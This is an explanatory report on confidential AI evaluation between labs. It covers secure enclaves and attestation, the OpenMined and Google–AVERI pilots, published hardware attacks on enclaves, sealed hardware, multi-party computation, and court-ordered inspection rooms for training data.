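Bucknall and colleagues found that methods for outside testing rarely accounted for the evaluator's privacy. They say OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and not on the fully secret one, because of the risk of leaks.

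It is hard to say how often private tests leak. Trask and colleagues, who tested a Google model inside an enclave in 2026, cite a study of 31 language models by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that test data had leaked into about half of them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the study's abstract gives no such fraction. The study also concerned mathematics tests that anyone can find online, so it is weak evidence about private prompts sent under a contract. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the enclave test, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and promises to log nothing have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. If they are right, an enclave mostly guards against a leak that nobody has documented. But an evaluator can't check such a promise, or tell a model that has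 trained on a test from one that is good at it.

### A trial run with public files

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data that its owners keep private, tried an enclave test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of one of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of a confidential test.

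Both organisations ran OpenMined's software, PySyft, on their own servers. Each stored its file there with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test program using only the mocks, and attach rules on which files it could use, how it would run and who would receive the result. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed the program. The servers sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result only to the researcher and shut down.

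Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. A real test would need far more computing time than asking GPT-2 five questions, but it would also need more careful review, because the staff would have something to lose if they approved the wrong program.

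The researcher could see GPT-2's entire architecture, which would be unacceptable with a secret model. Participants also found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for secure pages.

The rules that the researcher attached apply a framework called structured transparency. Trask and several co-authors proposed it in 2020 for cases in which people want others to use information for an agreed purpose without opening it to every other use. They divided the aim into five parts:

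- **Input privacy:** a computer can process the information without anyone else reading it.
- **Output privacy:** the result does not reveal the information behind it.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can tell that the information is genuine.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can tell that the result came from the agreed computation.
- **Flow governance:** the parties have settled who may change the rules.

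Under structured access, as Shevlane described it, only the model's owner sets the rules of use. Structured transparency lets both sides set them, which suits two organisations that each have secrets to protect.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Before a lab sends a secret to someone else's computer, it needs to know that the operator can't read the computer's memory and that the computer is running the agreed program, not one that copies everything. Trask and colleagues call these properties privacy and veracity, and explain how an enclave provides them.

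The chip's maker burns a secret number into each processor during manufacture. The processor uses this number to derive a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key, and the maker publishes a certificate that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. If the secret number leaks, or the maker loses control of the keys it uses to sign certificates, any guarantee that depends on them is unreliable.

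When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption does not protect the data if the software inside the enclave sends it out or leaves open a remote login that lets an administrator change the code. The parties therefore have to know all the software in the enclave, from the firmware and operating system to the test program. They use versions of this software that don't support a keyboard, screen or remote login, and programs that can send messages only in approved ways.

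The machine identifies this software by measuring it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes the fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. On Intel's chips, as Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes, the fingerprints go into runtime measurement registers. A program can add to such a register but can't overwrite it:

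new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next layer)

The final value depends on every layer and on their order, so a change anywhere gives a different result.

The chip then signs these values to produce the attestation report, which also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. A lab that encrypts its data with this key knows that only this enclave can decrypt it. Without this key, an operator could show the lab a valid report from one enclave but send the data to a different machine.

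A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. With a reproducible build, public source code always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can build the software, compute its fingerprint and compare. A single honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

Each lab checks three things before it releases any data. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificate. The report must include a random number the lab has just sent, which shows the report is new. The fingerprints must match the software the lab agreed to.

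The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, so the labs have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because every customer runs the same firmware, so an operator can't alter it to target one lab. Researchers have still found ways to attack enclaves, and these attacks matter most when the operator is the party with a motive to attack.

### Reviewing code that the other side has hidden

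Attestation lets two labs confirm which program an enclave is running, but they have to agree on the program first. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could both read a short public program that compares two numbers and deletes them, check that an enclave is running it, and type in their bank balances. Two AI labs have a harder task because their program contains secrets. The owner's code for running the model reveals how the model is built, and the evaluator's grading code reveals how the evaluator judges answers.

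Trask and colleagues rely on the fact that any such program consists of small, ordinary operations. The function that adds two tables of numbers is in a public library, though a particular sequence of such functions may be secret. A lab may therefore hide parts of its code if a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only functions on an approved list. The list can include addition, for example, but not opening a network connection. The other lab can't read the hidden code but knows that the code can't directly send anything out.

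Hidden code could still leak information through the permitted result. If the enclave releases 2,000 three-digit scores, they could carry about 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. That is a negligible part of a model's weights, which take up many gigabytes, but it is enough for about 400 words of English, or twenty short test prompts. Limiting the size of the result therefore protects weights much better than prompts, and it is safest to send the result only to the lab that wrote the prompts.

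With PySyft, a complete test takes seven steps:

1. The owner prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and grading code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave.
3. Each asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to develop against. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
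5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, with any parts it wants hidden blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and gives the result to whoever they chose in advance.

The party that starts the enclave has one extra power, which is to switch it off. This is less dangerous than an API owner's power to end access, because the enclave's host can't see the model's answers and so can't stop the test in response to them.

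### The pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

OpenMined later wrote that the 2024 trial missed its main goal because the two organisations had no confidential files of their own to protect. Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that a Gemini model had been tested with confidential material on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing body that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, ran the first test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a second test, in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content specific to Singapore. "Double-blind" here means that the owner can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights.

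AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 test with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
| Test | Five public biology questions | Unused private prompts |
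| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Hardware | AMD processor, one type of NVIDIA GPU (H100) | Intel processor, a single H100 with 80 GB of memory |
| Who verified the enclave | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Who received the result | The researcher who started the test | AVERI |

AVERI received the model's answers, not just the summary scores that leave the enclave in Trask and colleagues' general design. It decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, mostly in words with a few figures. In such a report, AVERI could describe a fault without revealing the prompts and decide how much detail was safe to share.

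But Google had no answers to read, so it could not check the grading by hand the way OpenAI checked its own automatic grader in 2025.

The pilot shows that the procedure can be completed, but nobody published a score for the model, so outsiders can't judge how useful the findings were. Fifteen of the technical report's thirty authors work at Google, and the rest belong to other organisations that took part. The report describes no attempt to break into the enclave.

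In the pilot, Google's machines processed AVERI's prompts without giving Google a readable copy, a protection that an API can't provide. Anthropic had no comparable protection against OpenAI in the 2025 cross-tests. An enclave can therefore limit what a partner does with shared information, as well as withhold information, as long as the enclave is closed to the partner.

Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5% but did not measure it. They took the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that pass between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's figure is plausible for a model that fits on one GPU, but it is a poor guide for a model spread across many.

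### What AVERI had to take on trust

The evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google, but parts of the protection depended on Google itself.

AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Full inspection would have required Google to rebuild Gemini's software from public library functions, which the team judged too large a job for the pilot. The software kept some of Google's own functions that were not on the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

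AVERI also could not build Google's operating system itself and compare fingerprints, because each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. Google does publish the source code and the expected values, and outsiders have validated its build process.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the original scheme each side does its own checking, but in the pilot the evaluator had to trust Google, the company it was protecting its prompts from.

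Any of these gaps might have let a dishonest Google read the prompts. There is no sign that it did, and doing so would have taken a deliberate scheme that put its cloud business at risk. A promise not to keep logs, by contrast, can fail because an engineer forgets to change a setting. The pilot therefore protected the prompts well against accidents but less well against a model owner determined to read them. That may be enough for an evaluator who mainly worries that prompts will accidentally end up in training data.

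An evaluator also needs to know that it is testing the model that customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner could swap versions between a test and a release, because the safest version may not be the most profitable. The fingerprints that Trask and colleagues describe cover the software, and their seven steps include no comparison with the weights behind Google's public API. An enclave could also compute a fingerprint of the weights, which the evaluator could compare from one test to the next. To check the tested model against the public one, the evaluator could send both a few prompts that it doesn't mind revealing and compare the answers.

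The pilot is much weaker evidence about protecting weights. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the weights stayed on Google's machines throughout. AVERI would not have received them in an ordinary API test either. A leak would also have done Google relatively little harm. Isaac and colleagues call the model "frontier class", but it was the cheapest in its family, at $0.10 for a million tokens of input. According to The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*, the model's successor answers 87% of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 67% for the tested model.

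The 2024 trial ran on a cloud that neither participant owned, but it used public files. The 2026 pilot used real secrets on a cloud that one of the participants owned. Neither test put one organisation's secret weights on a machine that another organisation controlled.

### Two competing labs in one enclave

AVERI was also an unusually safe partner. It sells no AI models, took no payment for the pilot, and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind. A government AI institute has no competing product either. A rival lab could profit from almost anything it learned, so labs would have to change several parts of the pilot to use it with each other.

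The labs would need a host, or at least a verifier, that neither of them controls. A neutral host is hard to find among the largest cloud companies, because Google builds its own models, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. An outside verifier may be easier to find. Google Cloud lets some customers have Intel check the attestation report instead of Google. The labs already have to trust Intel as the maker of the processor, so this adds no new party to trust. But Google Cloud described the option for its general-purpose C3 machines, and the pilot ran on an A3 machine with a GPU.

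Code review would be more awkward between rivals. AVERI could read parts of Google's code without becoming a threat, but OpenAI's engineers would be looking for ideas, even unintentionally. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so even small design details can be very valuable. Two rivals would want to black out nearly everything, and each could still infer something about the other's hidden code from the list of approved functions. They could appoint a neutral reviewer to read both sides' code, but the reviewer would then know secrets from both labs, the same risk that Charnock and colleagues saw with outside evaluators.

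The labs would also need much more hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Just holding it would take 25 GPUs of the kind used in the pilot. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many GPUs as their next milestone. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in these clusters could leak details of the model.

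An enclave would also hide copying from the model's owner. OpenMined states that Google saw neither the evaluators' prompts nor the model's responses. This did not matter with AVERI, which has no model to train, but a rival lab could fill a safety test with coding tasks and keep the answers as training data, and the owner would have no logs to show it. To limit this, the code that both labs approve could stop the test after an agreed number of exchanges and report only how many prompts fell under each subject. Like the summary records that an API owner could keep, these totals would reveal a large coding campaign but might miss a small one.

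Rivals could also use an enclave for deeper tests than AVERI ran. The pilot used only prompts and answers, which an API could have handled if secrecy had not mattered. Trask and colleagues list tests that require the weights, such as activation probing, which examines the signals inside a model as it runs. An approved program could run these tests in an enclave and release only the findings. But the tester would need to know enough about the model's structure to write the program. The 2024 team suggested letting testers propose such programs through parts of the model's interface, without showing them the architecture, but left the method to future work.

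The two sides still need a contract. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle to enclave testing was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing. Even AVERI's prompts relied on ordinary legal protection before they reached the enclave, because MLCommons's suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms. Competitors would probably negotiate for longer than Google and AVERI did. They could spread that effort across many tests in both directions by reusing approved software, but AI labs often change the software that runs their models. Each change alters the software's fingerprint, so the other side would have to approve the software again.

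Public bodies may take on part of this work. In March 2026 a centre for AI testing at NIST, the American standards agency, signed a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They will use OpenMined's software to study ways to run tests when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

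The government centre has its own reasons to want secret tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre, now called CAISSI, developed with the company Scale AI. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models adapt to widely available ones. New laws will also increase demand for outside audits. MINT Research reports that from 2028 Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance.

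The NIST agreement does not mention tests between competing companies. But if it led to standard enclave software that a public body had built and checked, two labs could start from that and would only need to review their own additions.

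## Putting model weights on a partner's machines

AVERI tested Gemini on Google's own cloud, so the weights never left Google's control. Between rival labs, a tester that doesn't trust the model's owner with its prompts could insist on running the model in its own data centre. A competitor's engineers would then have physical access to the machines holding the weights. AI companies already accept a milder version of this risk for paying customers.

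### Gemini in a customer's building

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on servers in a customer's building, for governments, banks and others that can't send their data elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that on 27 August 2025 Google made Gemini generally available on it for air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection, and in preview for connected ones. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google said the servers could be in a customer's or a partner's data centre.

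The platform supports two hardware protections. Intel's TDX encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, so the physical machine's administrator can't read it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the two together protect model weights, prompts and answers in memory and on the links between chips. The GPU releases its keys only after both chips have passed attestation. Dell, which sells servers for the product, says models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory.

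*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's older Hopper chips left traffic between GPUs unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell chips encrypt it for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. A model too large for eight GPUs would also need protection for the traffic between servers.

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require the customer to stop using the software and delete all copies when the subscription ends. Google needs this clause more than it would with an API, because at an air-gapped site it can't monitor how the customer uses the model or cut off access remotely. The audit logs Google advertises are for the customer to read.

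Cirrascale, which rents out AI servers, also offers Gemini. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a reposted press article, quotes the company as saying that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the weights are "completely outside of Google". The article contrasts this with Google Distributed Cloud, but StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* says Cirrascale's service runs in combination with it. The press article also says the model vanishes when someone unplugs the server, which fits NVIDIA's description of encryption keys that the GPU destroys when it resets.

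Google has therefore accepted that valuable weights can run on machines it doesn't hold. But a rival lab would have a much stronger motive than a bank to break the protection, because it could study Gemini's design, retrain the model and build on it, while a bank could do little with a copy except avoid paying.

### Apple's models on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple began moving some of its AI models to Google's data centres. Its Private Cloud Compute service, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, had until then run only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's security chip.

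Apple decided not to rely on enclaves alone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several additional safeguards:

- Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, to which it can add entries but not alter old ones. This makes it harder for someone to slip in a doctored machine.
- Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one company's chip is not enough.
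- The keys sit in a separate virtual machine that takes no input from outside.
- Apple's devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

These measures would also suit two AI labs, since they limit how much either must trust the host. But Apple's promises covered users' data and did not mention its model weights. Apple also had less reason to worry about the weights. NVIDIA describes the models as built by Apple and Google together, and Wccftech reports that Apple distilled its cloud model from a licensed Gemini model. If that is right, Google would learn little by stealing a model distilled from its own.

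### Breaking enclaves for less than $1,000

Two university teams published three attacks on server enclaves in the autumn of 2025. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and the socket it plugs into. The attacks are inexpensive but require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What it exposed | Affected technology |
|---|---|---|---|
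| WireTap | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation reports | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Protected memory, which the attacker could also alter | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel's signing keys, and secret keys inside AMD enclaves | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

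SGX protects a single program, while TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. KU Leuven announced a second attack, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) noted that it particularly concerns cloud customers who use enclaves to keep their data from the cloud company.

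TEE.fail matters most to AI labs because it broke current hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue extend their earlier WireTap work to DDR5 memory and report extracting signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts and simple tools. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which whoever runs the server already has.

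An attacker with an Intel signing key can produce a valid attestation report for an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues used this to run GPU programs, including software for chatting with a language model, without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did not need to break NVIDIA's chip, because its protection depends on the processor beside it. Gemini's on-premises version relies on the same combination of Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, though Chuang and colleagues did not attack it. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack, called TEE.fail, outside a laboratory.

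Two other attacks on AMD's enclaves need no added hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software could extract the root secret that AMD's EPYC Milan server processors use to derive the key that signs their attestation reports. The second attack, Fabricked, lets a malicious cloud company read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. It exploits the motherboard's firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Cloud companies control this firmware, so AMD designed its enclaves to protect customers even if the firmware can't be trusted, but Fabricked defeated that protection.

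Research on NVIDIA's side has found smaller problems so far. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined how data pass between processor and GPU in confidential mode. The processor encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but not some information about how they were queued. The researchers concluded that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", and reported their findings to NVIDIA. They also found much of NVIDIA's system hard to examine because it is proprietary, so a lab has little independent evidence about it.

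### What the chip makers refuse to cover

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that attacks with physical access fall outside what its memory encryption promises, and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. It pointed to a feature on its newest server chips that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same chip generations among those affected by the later attack, which Intel again called out of scope.

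AMD took the same position on the Leuven team's report and TEE.fail, and said it planned no fixes. In December 2025, however, it released fixes for a different physical attack on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as also outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing should stop interposers from leaking data or code, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". They rely on Intel and AMD to protect data in the processor's own memory. Ten weeks later, Chuang and colleagues defeated that protection with equipment a hobbyist could afford.

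Intel and AMD can't easily fix this with an update. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel weakened its memory encryption when it moved enclaves from personal computers to servers, so that it could protect up to one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that no software update could change the part of the chip that does the encryption. The researchers expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

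The chip makers' argument is reasonable because they designed server enclaves for guarded data centres, where a cloud company has little reason to attack its customers and much to lose if it does. But a rival lab that hosts another lab's weights has physical possession of the machines, control of the operating system and a strong motive to attack. Intel and AMD explicitly exclude attackers with that kind of access from their threat models.

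The theft could also be hard to notice. The model's owner would normally send the key to its weights only after checking an attestation report. If the host could forge that report, the owner would send the key to an unprotected machine without seeing anything wrong. Under the value limit that Stephenson and colleagues derived, a single host with a 10% chance of being caught stays honest only if the penalty is at least nine times what the weights are worth to it. If the weights were worth the $1.5 billion that a frontier model may cost to train, the penalty would have to be at least $13.5 billion. Few contracts between labs would include a penalty that large, and few companies could pay it.

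If one lab has to host the test, the owner of the weights is therefore the better choice. The owner could attack the enclave to read the tester's prompts, but those are worth far less than a model, and the tester can write new ones. Google and AVERI used this arrangement. The arrangement doesn't suit a project in which both labs contribute weights, for example to study how two models behave together.

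### A neutral host

A host that neither lab controls would put the hardware out of both labs' reach. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the physical attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so enclaves in a cloud company's guarded data centre are harder to attack. Chuang and colleagues similarly advise users to make sure they trust their cloud.

The largest cloud companies have stakes in particular labs, so the labs might turn to a smaller company without its own models. That company would be more neutral but would have less business to lose if it were caught stealing. Bribing one of its technicians would cost little compared with the value of a frontier model.

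The labs must also be able to verify that an enclave is at the neutral site, because an attacker could extract a signing key from a machine in his own workshop and use it to forge reports that appear to come from any location. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues noticed that several blockchain projects had started to check where their machines were. Some also planned to accept only specific processors that they knew to be in secure places. Intel supports a related check, in which a machine's owner shows during attestation that it holds the machine's certificate.

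With such a list, a lab would refuse to send its weights to any processor that the neutral host had not registered. Apple's ledger of Google's machines serves a similar purpose. But the check only identifies the machine, and can't show whether an employee with a key to the room has opened the machine. It also doesn't protect a lab that agreed to let its rival host the enclave, since the machine would be where both sides expected it.

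Neutral hosting also protects against attacks such as Fabricked, which need a dishonest host. It does not make the enclave stronger, so the labs would still be relying on the host's honesty as much as on the hardware. That may be acceptable for a test of a few days, but a year-long project would expose the weights to many more staff and maintenance visits.

### Hardware that destroys its own secrets

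Another approach is to make the machine safe even when a rival controls it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a design for this called FlexHEG. The design is meant mainly for agreements between governments that don't trust each other, but it would also suit two labs.

FlexHEG places an AI chip and all its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it and enforce agreed rules. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs its reports. It could also burn out microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

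The enclosure would address the weakness behind the 2025 attacks. An interposer has to reach the connection between the processor and its memory, and in a FlexHEG device that connection is inside the seal. The model's owner could also encrypt the weights so that only particular devices could decrypt them. A partner could then use the model privately on its own premises without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues say the devices could also be used for tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets.

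None of this was available to buy when they wrote in April 2025. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach and that early versions may be less secure. Both sides would also need to trust the factory, because a weakness hidden during manufacture would defeat the seal. For this reason, they want the design to be open source and the supply chain open to inspection.

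Labs could start with simpler protections. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems might use locks, seals, basic sensors and cameras, and wipe their memory if someone gains unauthorised access. A lab could put a sealed rack with its own camera in a partner's data centre today. A seal alone only shows afterwards that someone opened the machine, when the weights may already be gone. But it raises the chance of discovery, which lowers the penalty needed to deter theft. By Stephenson and colleagues' formula, if that chance is 50%, the penalty needs only to equal the value of the weights. A memory wipe that works fast enough would prevent the theft.

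Even a perfect enclosure would leave distillation possible. Petrie and colleagues admit that their device can't evaluate how someone uses the result of a computation. As with an ordinary enclave, the owner would have no record of the answers a partner collected.

### Computing without decrypting the weights

Two cryptographic methods do not need trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. A rival could host an encrypted model without being able to decrypt it. Multi-party computation spreads the work over several computers so that none of them sees the complete secret.

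The basic idea of multi-party computation is simple. The owner splits each weight *w* into two random-looking shares,

*w* = *w₁* + *w₂*

and gives one to each computer. To multiply the weight by a number *x* that both know, each computer multiplies its own share, because

*w₁x* + *w₂x* = *wx*

For example, the owner could split a weight of 7 into 103 and −96. If *x* is 5, one computer calculates 515 and the other calculates −480, which add up to 35. Neither share on its own reveals the 7.

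In a safety test the prompt is secret too, so the computers must multiply two numbers that are both split between them, which requires exchanging messages. A model performs at least one multiplication for most of its weights each time it produces a token, so the messages add up to an enormous amount of traffic. Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages but usually much more computation.

If each lab ran one of the computers, neither would need a neutral host, a chip maker's certificate or a sealed box. A lab that opened its own machine would find only half of each number. This protection is much stronger than an enclave's, but the method is far too slow for most tests.

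Duddu and He cited a speed of five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, a 400-token answer would take 33 hours, and the 52,000 exchanges in Anthropic's largest 2025 test of a single model would take one set of machines almost 200 years. A thousand sets would still need about ten weeks. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 12 hours per token.

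Some narrow tests might be worth the wait. A test with 600 multiple-choice questions needs only one token per answer, so the small model could finish in about 50 hours, plus the time to read the questions. The trillion-parameter model would need about ten months, and its owner would probably have replaced it by then.

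## Clean rooms and supervised inspection of models and data

Enclaves and encrypted computation only help with questions that someone can write as a program. Clean rooms exist for more exploratory work, since a safety researcher often doesn't know the right question at first. She reads some of the training data, notices something odd and changes her search, and by then she has seen material the owner wanted to hide.

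### Searching a training set without reading it

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to see how much an outsider could learn about a private training set without reading it, and in particular whether the set contained knowledge about dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, and mixed in a private collection from the UK's AI institute. That collection contained a lot of sensitive information about three biological agents used as proxies for more dangerous ones: *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless soil bacterium; the influenza virus; and RSV, a common respiratory virus.

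The search went through five steps:

1. The evaluator studied mock versions of the documents.
2. It wrote a search program and tried it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. OpenMined's software ran the approved program on the real documents, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI's staff inspected the results and released only a summary.

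The program scored documents with a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. In its usual form,

score = (times the word appears in the document) × log(all documents ÷ documents containing the word)

In a set of 200,000 documents, a word found in only 20 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, while a word found in half of them gets 0.7.

The search flagged roughly 60 documents. It found 79% of the relevant ones for *subtilis*, 60% for RSV and 57% for influenza. Many of the flagged documents were false alarms, and for RSV only 11% were relevant. EleutherAI could calculate these rates because it knew which documents were sensitive. An evaluator searching a lab's real training data would not know what the search had missed. EleutherAI therefore suggests that the owner might release a few sample documents to show the evaluator why a search went wrong, which would mean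 a person reading some of the data again.

The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program unchanged on the promised data, a problem the project left to future work. An enclave could help by proving which program ran.

The owner can also refuse a question. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe an earlier use of OpenMined's software at Dailymotion, a French video site. Outside researchers asked whether its recommendation system favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved their code, and they found that the system did not do so disproportionately. In every deployment up to then, the owner could reject any question, so companies may not accept the research that matters most. Beers and Toner want laws that would compel owners to cooperate with important projects. Two labs could achieve some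 of this with a contract that lists the questions neither may refuse.

### Reading training data under a court order

Courts already compel AI companies to open their training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. To prove copying, the publishers had to search data that the companies treat as secret. The rules for one part of it are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), which covers data that Microsoft held and that had served to refine OpenAI's models after their main training. Microsoft and the publishers agreed on these terms, and the judge approved them:

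- **Room:** Microsoft chose a secure site and opened it from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, with five days' notice. Searches could run overnight by arrangement.
- **People:** The publishers named each inspector to Microsoft five business days ahead. Inspectors signed a non-disclosure agreement, showed government identification and signed a log when they came and went.
- **Devices:** They worked on a secured laptop without access to unauthorised machines. They could not bring phones, cameras or drives. They could ask for extra software seven days in advance, and Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse it.
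- **Notes:** They could record file names, counts and match scores on a separate computer, but no training data, and they could not encrypt the notes. They copied the notes out at the end of the day under supervision.
- **Copies:** They could save limited extracts in a special folder for use in court papers. Microsoft then had seven business days to release them or object.
- **Monitoring:** Microsoft could watch from outside the room, but only to check for copying. It had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.

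If Microsoft objected to an extract, the two sides had three more business days to discuss it before they went to the judge. A disputed page could take two weeks to reach her. That delay may be tolerable in a lawsuit that lasts years, but a lab that wants a rival to inspect a model before release may have only a few weeks for the whole inspection.

Similar rooms have become common in copyright cases against AI companies. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a California judge had adopted one for OpenAI's data, with a computer cut off from the internet, in a case brought by authors. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) sets out much the same arrangement for a case against Anthropic. Courts do not always limit plaintiffs to inspecting data in these rooms. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025)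 describes an order that required OpenAI to give the authors a complete dataset, under a security protocol that the court kept sealed.

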